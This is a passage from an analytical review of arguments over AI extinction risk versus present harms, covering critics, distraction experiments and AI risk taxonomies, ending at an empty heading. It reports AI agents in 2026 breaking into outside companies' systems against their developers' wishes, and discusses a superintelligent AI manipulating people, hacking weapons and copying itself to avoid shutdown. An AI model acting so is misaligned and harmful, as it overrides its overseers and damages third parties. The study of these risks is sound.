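Some critics argue that restricting AI models would gain at most a few months, because freely available models soon catch up with the best ones. Governments that wanted more time would need ever stricter controls on research and publication. The critics cite the US government's attempts to restrict encryption software, which it feared would help criminals. Courts and officials eventually reversed those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The critics prefer to build resilience through measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would help against attacks whether or not AI was involved. They concede that resilience has a major political weakness, because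 it requires many agencies to cooperate and the US government does this badly.

*What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) explicitly limits its framework to a future without some discontinuity, such as AI that rapidly improves itself. This narrows the dispute with people who fear extinction, because many of them expect such a discontinuity.

Some critics of the technology industry also object to the label "normal". Watters (2026) rejected it in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk for a series on AI in education. The AI Futures Project objects from the opposite direction, because it thinks the label makes AI sound too weak.

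### Who bears the risks and who gets to define them

People who agree that AI is dangerous can still object to who decides which dangers count. In *AI and the falling sky* (*Journal of Medical Ethics*, 2024), Jecker, Atuire and colleagues argue that headlines about extinction divert attention from the fair distribution of AI's risks and benefits. Their evidence about institutions includes a 2019 review of 84 AI ethics documents, in which more than a third of the principles came from the United States and Britain and no African or South American country was represented.

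Missing data can have a similar effect. As of 2018, an average American household could generate a data point every six seconds, while an average household in Mozambique, where about 90 percent of people lacked internet access, generated none. A medical AI system trained on such data could overlook the needs of the Mozambican household, whose members would have little chance to complain.

Jecker and colleagues say part of the problem is one of epistemic justice, meaning fairness in whose knowledge counts. They object that longtermists claim to speak for all humanity, although most of the prominent ones come from a narrow group of wealthy, educated Westerners. Other traditions might weigh the same risks differently. An ethic based on *ubuntu*, a southern African idea of solidarity, can permit some partiality toward people alive now, whereas utilitarianism requires maximizing everyone's well-being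 impartially.

They also argue that if AI wiped out humanity, it would not wrong the future people who never came to exist. That may answer the argument from future generations, but extinction would also kill everyone alive at the time. That includes everyone in Mozambique, many of whom would have gained nothing from AI and had no say in building it. Justice is therefore a better reason to give them a voice in decisions about extreme risks than to ignore those risks.

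To support their view of priorities, Jecker and colleagues cite a *Nature* survey in which 58 percent of 1,600 scientists worried that AI results could entrench bias or discrimination. But the survey was about AI tools in science, so we can't tell from it how the scientists would have ranked bias against extinction. They make a better argument when they call for consistency. Governments that slowed AI because it might end civilization, they say, should also do more about nuclear weapons, climate change and drug-resistant microbes, which Jecker and colleagues consider at least as likely to become existential threats.

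They would also count the benefits of AI. AI has already helped researchers find two new antibiotics, halicin and abaucin, and a general slowdown could delay other drugs. They recommend a "wide-angle lens" that takes existential risk seriously alongside other concerns. This is close to Hendrycks's "yes/and", but they put more emphasis on who assesses the risks.

### Systems that don't work

Many warnings about AI assume that it works as advertised. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) calls this the functionality assumption and collects evidence against it. The paper draws on 283 cases from 2012 to 2021, selected from a database of more than 800, in which a failure of the technology reportedly caused harm. In one, Michigan's MIDAS system falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud. One person falsely accused had to file for bankruptcy,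 and the state took two years to clear him.

They sorted the failures into four groups:

- *Impossible tasks*, such as detecting criminality from a person's face.
- *Engineering failures*, such as bad design or missing safety features.
- *Failures after deployment*, for example when conditions change or someone attacks the system.
- *Failures of communication*, in which a seller exaggerates what a product can do.

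Raji and colleagues called fear of losing control over a highly intelligent agent "extremely premature". They reasoned that anyone who worries an AI will pursue the wrong objective too well must assume that developers can get it to pursue any objective at all. They connected this to "criti-hype", the historian Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that repeats a company's inflated claims in order to condemn them. For example, critics feared that Cambridge Analytica could manipulate voters with personality profiles, but its product was barely better than chance at scoring personalities.

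They applied the same standard to research on bias. Auditors of hiring software often check that the selection rate for a protected group is at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate, but rarely check whether the software identifies good employees. A program that picked applicants at random from a large enough pool would usually pass such an audit, so the fairness debate can make a useless product look respectable.

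By late 2026, the general claim that AI doesn't work was out of date, although AI was still unreliable at some kinds of work. Agents could break into real companies' systems, which requires a great deal of technical skill. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports rapid progress on tasks with easily verified answers. It also reports that when leading agents conducted open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

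More capable AI doesn't fix the tools that Raji and colleagues criticized. No model, however much it improves, can predict from a face whether someone will commit a crime. Even an ordinary prediction can fail because of a design mistake that better technology won't necessarily correct. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay describes a hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous response to infection, that missed two-thirds of cases. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly copying the diagnosis it was supposed to make.

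Loss of control is still possible when AI systems are unreliable. The agents that broke into outside systems were good at hacking but failed to do what their developers wanted. Whether one calls that a malfunction or misalignment, high ability combined with poor reliability is more worrying than low ability alone.

Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, still objects to describing such events with phrases like "rogue agency". He argues that a language model only predicts likely text and has no concept of truth, and that humanlike metaphors misdirect public concern and derail regulation. His objection is a useful reminder that a company set up the test and can be liable for it. But describing how a model works doesn't limit what it can do, and the owner of a hacked server suffers the same damage whether or not the attacker understands anything.

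### Distraction, human frailty and checkpoints

Most of the criticisms so far lead to a claim about priorities. Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed three arguments from the popular press and tested each premise. They use "existential risk" to mean only a risk of human extinction. Their version of the distraction argument has this form:

1. Discussion of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment in AI; it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they advocate self-regulation; it lets companies turn public discussion toward the future; and it leads politicians to focus legislation on future AI.
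2. If it has those effects, it distracts from the harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from the harms that AI causes today.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but Swoboda and colleagues doubt them. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. For example, investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than warnings about existential risk. On legislation, California's governor signed bills against deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models.

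Swoboda and colleagues also cite an analysis by Erich Grunewald, which found that interest in AI ethics had grown or held steady while concern about extinction rose. This counts against the claim that present harms lost attention outright. But a claim of distraction depends on how much attention those harms would have received without the extinction warnings, which the analysis can't show. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some distraction may occur.

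Their reconstruction also leaves out a simpler argument. Calo answers "why not both?" by saying that money and attention are finite. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, add that governments pass only so many laws a year and that people take cues from one another about what to notice. This argument doesn't require executives to dominate anything, but it does require that the attention going to extinction would otherwise have gone to bias or privacy, rather than to an unrelated topic such as sports. Even if it would have gone to bias, the diversion would be a mistake only if bias deserved the attention more. The distraction argument therefore can't show that extinction is a minor risk, because it already assumes that extinction deserves less attention than bias.

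The second argument concerns human frailty, which includes ignorance, carelessness, malice and the failings of organizations. If AI can cause extinction only in combination with such frailty, reducing frailty reduces the risk. Societies have other reasons to reduce frailty, so they need not spend much on AI takeover scenarios.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that much of the risk comes from human failings. But a fix for carelessness has to be specific, and people may need to study extreme scenarios to learn which kinds of carelessness matter. If "frailty" covers every decision that leads to a bad outcome, the first premise is true of all technology and gives no guidance. Frailty may also be hard to cure. As a small example, Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they expected too much of companies, since the precautions existed and people failed to use them.

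The third argument is that humanity would pass several checkpoints before a superintelligent AI could kill everyone, and could stop at any of them. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one." Richards and colleagues argue in more detail that species have driven others extinct by competing for resources, overhunting their prey or changing the environment, and that AI does none of these on its own. They add that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. It could do without people only in a fully automated economy, which would take a long time to build and give people many chances to reconsider.

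Swoboda and colleagues find the later checkpoints unconvincing, because a superintelligent AI could earn money on financial markets, manipulate people, hack weapons systems and copy itself to many computers before anyone tried to switch it off. This reply relies heavily on defining superintelligence as far better than people at nearly everything. Hacking wouldn't immediately give the AI a chip factory, so if it killed everyone early, it might run out of working hardware. But it would have this reason to keep people alive only until it could maintain its own hardware.

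They consider not building such an AI more promising, if people can recognize a dangerous system in advance and agree to stop. Both conditions are uncertain, since new abilities have surprised developers before and no leading company joined the six-month pause the Future of Life Institute requested. In a gradual process like the production web, companies could also pass every checkpoint without anyone deciding to automate the whole economy.

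### If the risk were real

The criticism about power would become more important if researchers could establish that AI had a 5 percent chance of killing everyone within 20 years. Governments would probably need the companies' help, and the companies would still profit from their products and prefer rules that hurt their competitors. A law that let three firms build advanced AI under license might reduce the danger while giving those firms great influence over everyone else. Officials would need independent advice about whether a looser or tighter rule would work just as well.

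The justice criticism would also remain valid. A slowdown might delay medical treatments, and surveillance of computing power might give rich countries control over poor ones. People harmed by these measures would have a claim to take part in the decision. A person denied a loan by a biased algorithm would still have suffered an injustice, however large the other danger was.

Much of the functionality criticism would also still apply if loss of control proved to be a real danger. A tool for detecting deceptive AI could fail as badly as the sepsis detector, with far worse results, and sellers would have a strong incentive to exaggerate what it could do. But nobody could still call concern about loss of control premature or speculative. The case for putting other risks first would be much weaker. So would the part of the ideology criticism that treats the danger as a product of strange beliefs,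 though critics could still ask what kind of future the builders of AGI want.

### The complaint that long lists dilute the warning

People who believe the risk is much higher than 5 percent may object to the broad framing for the opposite reason. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book about superintelligent AI *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If the title is right, listing extinction beside biased hiring and false information is misleading, as it would be for a doctor to list a heart attack among several minor complaints. Yudkowsky has used the deliberately clumsy name "AI notkilleveryoneism" for his concern, to separate it from the broader meanings of "AI safety".

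The practical worry is that governments could work through a long list of risks but leave out the hardest one. They might fund bias audits, label fake videos and require companies to publish safety plans, then say they had acted on AI risk. None of these measures would stop a company from building superintelligence. Hendrycks had a milder version of this worry when he kept the 2023 statement short.

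The complaint depends on confidence that extinction is likely. For someone who thinks it is possible but unlikely, a list that includes it among other serious risks is accurate. Warning only about extinction can also lose allies who care more about fraud or surveillance. Lesser incidents can make the warning about extinction more believable. Kapoor and Narayanan observed that the public reacted fiercely to the 2026 incidents although the harm was relatively small, and they credited the safety community with keeping pressure on companies.

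Some critics worry that warnings about extinction distract people from present harms, while others worry that discussing present harms alongside extinction dilutes concern about extinction. Both groups assume that attention is limited. Researchers can partly test the first concern by showing people warnings about extinction and then asking how much they care about present harms.

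## Experiments on whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Warnings about extinction could draw attention away from present harms in several ways. The public might worry less about biased hiring software, editors might run fewer stories about it, foundations might stop funding research on it, and legislators might drop a hearing on it. One of these effects could occur without the others. A newspaper reader can easily worry about two things, but a committee with time for only one more hearing has to choose. The main experiments are about public concern. The evidence on media coverage, research funding and lawmakers' time consists mostly of counts, surveys and comparisons over time.

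### Three experiments on public concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim on 10,800 people. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples by gender and political ideology. The first study, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't decide after seeing the results which comparison would count as the test.

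Each study had four groups. One read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short opening text. Another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that all of them would have much the same tone.

The participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits on up to three measures:

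- *Capability*: how likely AI is to cause the outcome or be capable of causing it.
- *Likelihood*: how likely the outcome is within the next ten years.
- *Impact*: how significant the outcome would be if it happened.

In the first study, Hoes and Gilardi asked only the capability question. They realized that answers to it might mix up likelihood and impact, so they asked about those two separately in the second study. In the third study, they asked all three questions.

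If extinction headlines distract people, those who read them should rate present harms lower than the control group does. The table shows how their ratings differed from the control group's.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Difference | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
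| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. The correction makes this test stricter, because someone who makes many comparisons will probably find a few large differences by luck. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies.

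The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but there was no corresponding fall in concern about present harms. That concern rose in six of the seven comparisons, although only the increase in the first study was statistically significant after correction. The results are therefore stronger evidence against a large distraction effect than for the idea that extinction warnings make people more worried about AI in general.

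The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of present harms in the second study, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It is the best evidence for distraction in these experiments. Biased software may seem less serious to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. But the drop didn't recur in the third study, which was larger. A rough calculation from that study's uncorrected p-values suggests that the extinction headlines are unlikely to have lowered any of its ten-point ratings of present harms by more than about 0.2 points. The conflicting results could be due to chance or to either of two differences in design. Half the participants in the second study were British, and each person rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while those in the third study rated all of them.

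In the third study, people in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely. They rated the impact of both about equally, which is surprising because existential harms could include human extinction. Some people may have given both nearly the highest score, or found extinction too remote to imagine. In either case, the impact ratings are a poor guide to how people would compare the two kinds of harm if they had to choose.

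Participants could rate both extinction risk and present harms eight out of ten, because the ratings in the table didn't require them to choose between the two. The argument that attention is finite is about what happens when people have to choose. In the earlier studies, Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to rank risks and say whether they would support a petition for responsible AI development, but the article tests the distraction claim only with the ratings.

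Five headlines are also much less exposure than the years of coverage that critics have in mind. By 2024, most people in the control group had probably already seen warnings about extinction, so the experiments measured the effect of adding a little more. Hoes described the result cautiously in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense" of alertness to present ones.

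Arvind Narayanan, who had co-written one of the early criticisms of the 2023 statement, responded to the article by saying that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished between distraction in individual opinions, which the experiments studied, and distraction among the groups that try to influence policy. He didn't think the second kind had happened either, because people working on AI safety and AI ethics had often benefited from each other's efforts even when they were unwilling to cooperate. That is an informed observer's judgment, but the experiments provide no evidence for it, because the average opinion of 4,800 Americans reveals little about how a foundation's board will divide its budget.

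### Which warnings might move people to act

Extinction warnings might also draw less public attention than other messages about AI, in which case they would do little to distract people from present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the 18 messages and picked the most and least compelling.

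This method forces respondents to choose, unlike the ratings in the Zurich experiments. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

With only three messages per theme, a single badly worded one can change a theme's result. One of the mental health messages, which described AI as a good therapist "until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", did badly enough to pull down the average for the whole theme. People picked the other two mental health messages as the most and least compelling about equally often. Different wording might have helped the existential messages too, although Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that the theme mattered more than the wording.

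Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, better than those about inequality and mental health. Such weapons could also kill enormous numbers of people, so respondents weren't simply indifferent to extreme risks. They may have found a warning more compelling when it named a familiar means of killing.

Trippenbach and colleagues work on public mobilization. Two of them are from the Seismic Foundation, one is from Blue State and one is from the Centre for Future Generations. They take extinction risk seriously and looked for other messages that would create public demand for measures against AI risk in general. This gave them a practical reason to want an accurate answer, but they also use the paper to argue for the kind of campaign they favor. They attribute the poor results for extinction messages to three causes that they didn't test: people are reluctant to think about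 death, have a poor grasp of exponential growth, and have no personal experience to compare with an AI takeover.

The study also didn't measure whether seeing an extinction message changed anyone's concern about jobs, so it didn't test distraction. But respondents who saw the themes side by side found jobs and children more compelling than extinction, which makes a large effect on public priorities less plausible. Lawmakers could still react differently. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that when the public doesn't rank an issue highly, elites and institutions mostly determine policy. In their survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, AI ranked below war, climate change and unemployment. A few well-connected people warning about extinction could therefore have more influence on a legislature than on the public.

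They also hope that people who mobilize over jobs or children will create demand for policies that reduce extreme risks too. Their proposed strategy depends on this effect, but the message test did not measure it. A parent who campaigns for limits on chatbots may have no interest in rules about superintelligence. The Zurich experiments included a group that read about present harms, which could help test whether such warnings raise or lower concern about extinction, but the article's regressions cover only the effects of the extinction headlines.

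### Attention, money and policy before and after spring 2023

A 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, which Swoboda and colleagues cite, covers some of what the experiments leave out. Interest in extinction from AI rose sharply in spring 2023, after the release of GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and the Center for AI Safety's statement. Grunewald compared several measures of attention to present harms before and after this period.

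Google searches for "algorithmic bias", "AI ethics" and some prominent critics of AI companies increased, while searches for lethal autonomous weapons declined. Several of these critics also gained Twitter followers faster than before.

ChatGPT had also made people more interested in AI generally, so Grunewald used a statistical model to separate interest in existential risk from interest in AI as a whole. Most of the estimated effects were too close to zero to distinguish from chance. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity usually varies), interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by about 0.3 standard deviations. Interest in copyright fell by about 0.3, and searches for "AI ethics" fell by about 0.1, with a plausible range of 0.02 to 0.24.

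The model assumes that no hidden factor affected both kinds of interest. That assumption is unlikely to hold, since a single interview could cover both extinction and bias and lead people to search for both. Grunewald called the search evidence weak for this reason. Searches for copyright are also a poor measure of concern about AI, because people look it up for many other reasons.

The funding evidence is more concrete but covers only a few organizations. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. The foundation also increased its annual support for DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

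These grants show that major funders hadn't abandoned the field a few months after the extinction warnings. But foundations can take months to approve a grant, so some of the decisions may have been under way by the spring. The figures also leave out organizations that applied and were turned down, where a diversion of funds would be easiest to see.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more extreme risks. The British government's AI Safety Summit the following month is some evidence that talk of extinction does distract from present harms. Three of its four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered threats to democracy, rights and fairness. The organizers said that other international and national bodies were better placed to deal with present harms. If those bodies did so,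 the summit's agenda wouldn't have taken much attention away from those harms.

Grunewald, who works on AI governance and is closer to the people worried about extinction, considered each of these pieces of evidence weak. He thought that together they gave some reason to doubt that distraction had happened so far. The analysis ended in 2023, so it can't show whether funders or governments changed their priorities later.

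### Evidence on the media, researchers and lawmakers since then

Some later studies cover a longer period, though none isolates the effect of extinction warnings. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that news coverage concentrates on tangible harms to society. Misuse was the second most prominent kind of risk in the news but third in a large collection of academic papers, and misinformation was also more prominent in the news. Talk of extinction hadn't pushed these subjects out of the news, though it may have reduced their coverage.

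*Whose Safety?* reports that safety papers grew from 0.5 percent of papers at ten major conferences in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025, overtaking ethics. It argues that the focus has moved away from harms that already affect the public. But the total number of papers nearly tripled, from 6,946 to 20,160, and the paper's own counts show that the number at the specialist ethics conferences more than tripled, from 138 to 459. Work at those conferences might have grown even more if some researchers hadn't chosen safety, perhaps because it offered more jobs and grants. Finding out would require tracking individual researchers and their funding.

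Extinction also doesn't dominate official documents about AI. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) examined 684 federal documents, including bills that never became law. Of these, 87 mentioned unfair discrimination and 38 mentioned AI pursuing its own goals against human interests, although 123 mentioned dangerous capabilities. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) found that 61 percent of 18 reports by state AI committees discussed discrimination or toxic content and none discussed AI pursuing its own goals. Extinction warnings can hardly have displaced discussion of bias in the state reports, but they could still have affected which problems lawmakers discussed in private or which bills they tried hardest to pass.

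*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 local elected officials in 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023, around the time of the extinction statement. Across both years, 52 percent favored checking AI hiring systems for bias, and 80 percent favored stricter data privacy rules. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 percent in 2022 to 74 percent in 2023. This rise is the opposite of what one would expect if extinction talk had made officials give up on ordinary rules. But ChatGPT's release between the two surveys is an obvious alternative explanation, and the combined figure for bias checks doesn't show whether support for them grew or fell.

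If lawmakers did neglect present harms, extinction warnings may not have been the reason. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studies six US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 and argues that promises about AI's benefits drew attention away from its current harms. Witnesses and senators spoke of curing cancer and stopping climate change. Stuart Russell, who had signed the extinction statement, testified that success in building AGI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion. Leach thinks that claims that AI is inevitable and that America must lead it also discouraged senators from considering stricter rules.

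Leach interpreted the testimony without measuring how much time each subject received, and two of the six hearings were about journalism and election deepfakes, which are present concerns. The argument is still a useful warning for studies of distraction, because a witness may mention extinction, enormous benefits and competition with China in one speech, and any of the three could cause a later loss of interest in bias.

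### How researchers could test the rest

To separate these causes, researchers would have to vary the extinction warnings while keeping other influences the same. To study lawmakers, they could offer briefings to several hundred state legislative offices and randomly assign each office to hear about extinction, present harms, both, or a subject unrelated to AI. Over the next year, they would record the hearings, bills and staff time each office devoted to a range of issues.

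The study also has to measure time spent on subjects other than AI. Suppose offices briefed on extinction spend ten more hours on it than the comparison offices. The briefing has distracted them from present harms from AI if they spend eight fewer hours on hiring bias, but not if the extra hours come from highway funding. A single briefing would probably have a small effect, so the study would need many offices, and even then it might miss the influence of years of lobbying.

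Funding is harder to study this way, because few foundations would let researchers influence their grants at random. Researchers could ask grant officers to divide an imaginary budget after reading different briefings, but people may be more generous to every cause when the money isn't real. A better study would compare actual spending by foundations that began funding work on extinction risk with spending by similar ones that didn't, over several years before and after the change. It would also need records of rejected applications.

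News editors could agree to publish a feature on extinction in one of two weeks, which researchers would pick at random. The researchers would then compare how many stories about fraud, bias and privacy each outlet ran in the two weeks. This would measure short-term competition for space, but not gradual changes in what reporters think is important.

Experiments on public concern could also be more demanding. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Before and after the talk, attendees said how large they thought the existential risk from AI was, how confident they were and how high a priority it should be. A talk is a stronger intervention than five headlines, but people who choose to attend one aren't typical, and a survey without a comparison group can't separate the effect of the talk from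 that of answering the same questions twice. Researchers could invite a broader group, randomly choose who attends, and ask everyone to divide 100 points among extinction, bias, fraud and problems unrelated to AI. Repeating the question a month later could show whether any change lasted.

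## What counts of risk lists and research papers show

Several teams have counted AI risk lists and research papers in ways that help show whether extinction warnings have pushed present harms aside. If they had, those harms might be missing from the lists that researchers, companies and governments publish, and researchers who study the two kinds of risk might have little to do with each other. The counts are good evidence of what people write about AI, but poor evidence of how dangerous it is.

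### Collecting 74 lists of AI risks

Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland maintain the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database. *The AI risk repository* explains how they built it. In 2024, they collected 17,288 records from database searches, citations and expert suggestions. They used a machine-learning tool to rank the records by likely relevance, and read titles and abstracts until relevant ones stopped appearing. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. By the end of 2025, they had accepted 31 of another 122 that people recommended, for a total of 74.

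To qualify, a document had to propose its own classification of AI risks across industries and countries. The team left out documents about a single kind of risk, such as unfair decisions, and anything not in English. Only 21 of the 74 documents came directly from the database search, so the collection depends partly on which documents experts knew and recommended.

The team then copied out every category and subcategory separately, which produced 1,725 entries. The number of distinct dangers is far smaller because many entries overlap. "Privacy risks" can be one entry and leaks of sensitive information another, and dozens of documents list their own versions of bias.

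The total also depends on how finely authors divide their lists. The first version of the MIT AI Risk Repository, released in August 2024, had 777 risks from 43 frameworks, according to MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy. The repository's *Repository Updates* (2024) put the December total at more than 1,000 risks from 56 frameworks. Its *Repository Update* (2025) reports that nine frameworks added in April 2025 brought about 600 more categories. The new frameworks averaged roughly 67 categories each, compared with 18 in the first version, so the jump reflects more detailed lists rather than riskier AI.

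### Who or what causes the harm

The repository's causal scheme adapts Roman Yampolskiy's earlier classification and asks three questions:

- *Entity*: does a human or an AI system cause the harm?
- *Intent*: is the harm an expected result of pursuing a goal, or an unexpected one?
- *Timing*: does it happen before or after deployment, when ordinary users start using the system?

Each question also has an "other" option for unclear or combined cases. Fraud that uses a clone of a relative's voice would count as human, intentional and post-deployment.

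AI systems cause the harm in 42 percent of the entries and humans in 38 percent. Intentional and unintentional harms each make up 35 percent. In the first version, the shares were 51 percent for AI and 34 percent for humans, according to ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*. The shares can evidently change a lot as the collection grows.

The counts also depend on wording, because the team coded each risk as its authors presented it. The team would code the cause as the AI if the authors wrote that a hiring system discriminates, but as human if they wrote that developers chose poor training data, even though both descriptions could apply to the same applicant's rejection. In 71 percent of the entries on unfair discrimination, authors present it as something an AI does. An ethics researcher might reasonably object that this wording leaves out the people who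 built and bought the system.

The label "intentional" can also mislead. About half of the entries on misaligned AI count as intentional because the AI causes harm in pursuit of its goal, though its developers may not have intended any harm.

Timing is the most unevenly split of the three, with about 62 percent of entries describing harm after deployment and only 13 percent describing harm before it. The break-ins of 2026 happened while companies were testing their agents, a stage that gets little coverage in most of these lists.

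### How often discrimination, misuse and misalignment appear

The repository groups risks by area of harm into seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. These divide into 24 subdomains. The average framework covers eight subdomains, and none covers more than 20.

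Malicious use appears in 73 percent of the frameworks, discrimination and toxicity in 70 percent, and AI pursuing its own goals against human ones in 49 percent. The comparison is a little unfair to misalignment, which is a single subdomain, while the other two are whole domains with three subdomains each. Some of the subdomains compare as follows:

| Subdomain | Share of frameworks | Usual cause, as authors present it |
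|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | AI, unintentional |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 60% | Human, intentional |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 56% | AI, unintentional |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 51% | Human, intentional |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 49% | AI, intentional |
| Concentration of power and unfair sharing of benefits | 41% | Human, intent divided |
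| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 37% | Human, intentional |
| Risks from many interacting AI systems | 7% | AI, intent divided |
| AI welfare and rights | 3% | Human, intent mostly unclear |

Discrimination ranks ahead of misalignment on this measure, but the percentages combine all years, so they can't show whether discrimination's share has risen or fallen.

The domain of AI system safety, failures and limitations appears in 78 percent of frameworks, more than any other. It includes ordinary malfunctions and systems whose decisions nobody can explain, as well as rogue AI, so the share of frameworks that cover rogue AI may be lower.

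Extinction isn't one of the 24 subdomains. As in the classifications by cause, it could result from several entries, including weapons and misaligned AI. We therefore can't use the repository to count how many authors consider extinction possible, only how many list dangers that might lead to it.

The team's coding of individual frameworks shows whether the same authors cover both ends of the range. Two of the 74 frameworks had no risks that the team could code. Of the other 72, about 20 include both unfair discrimination and AI pursuing its own goals, 24 include only discrimination, 15 include only misaligned goals, and 13 include neither. If the two choices were unrelated, about 21 frameworks would include both. People who write broad lists therefore seem about equally likely to include misaligned goals whether or not they include discrimination. This is weak evidence about more specialized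 authors, since the team excluded documents on a single kind of risk.

Coding by headings can also miss what a document discusses. The repository lists Critch and Russell's taxonomy as covering neither unfair discrimination nor AI pursuing its own goals, yet one of their main stories is about unfair arrest predictions. Their categories describe who is responsible rather than the kind of harm. A single reviewer coded each entry, and nobody has yet tested whether outsiders would make the same choices.

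### Thirteen systemic risks

In a separate review, *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) looked only for large-scale risks. They searched three academic databases for AI papers containing phrases such as "existential risk", "systemic harm" and "societal impact", and kept 86 of the 1,781 documents they found. They use "systemic risk" in the European Union's sense, which covers only risks from general-purpose models, but they also drew on papers about AI in general.

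In their review of 86 papers, Uuk and colleagues list 13 categories of risk: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare. The list includes both discrimination and loss of control, but it is alphabetical and doesn't rank them. Uuk and colleagues don't report how many papers discuss each category, so their review doesn't show which categories get more attention.

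Most of the review's 13 categories have a close match in the repository. The differences arise largely because the review looked for large-scale harm. It has separate categories for democracy and irreversible change, but not for fraud or toxic content. Irreversible change means lasting damage to social structures, culture or relationships that people may be unable to undo. This is the closest of the 13 to an existential category, although it could also include lesser harms, such as the permanent loss of a valuable custom.

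The review also lists 50 sources of risk, such as biased training data, terrorist access and dangerous development races, separately from the risks themselves. The repository, however, counts competition among AI developers as a risk, so the two totals cover different things. The projects are also not fully independent, because Risto Uuk and Peter Slattery worked on both.

### Why common risks aren't necessarily likely ones

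Neither project estimates the likelihood or severity of the risks it covers. Uuk and colleagues describe the literature without judging whether any of it is plausible, and *The AI risk repository* says it could not capture likelihood, severity or interactions between risks.

The number of lists that mention a risk is a poor measure of how widely it is recognized. The repository contains three lists from 2021 to 2023 whose first author is Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind. They build on one another, but each counts separately. A group that keeps updating its list can therefore make a risk look more widely recognized, even if nobody outside the group has changed their mind. The MIT team also based its own domains on one of these lists, but had to add a domain for AI system safety because the original had no suitable place for those risks.

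A risk that few frameworks include may be new. Only 7 percent of frameworks cover risks from interactions among many AI systems, but most of the others focus on language models rather than on agents that act on their own. Judging how likely or severe a risk is requires other evidence, such as expert ratings in a Delphi study that reuses the repository's categories.

### Who writes papers with whom

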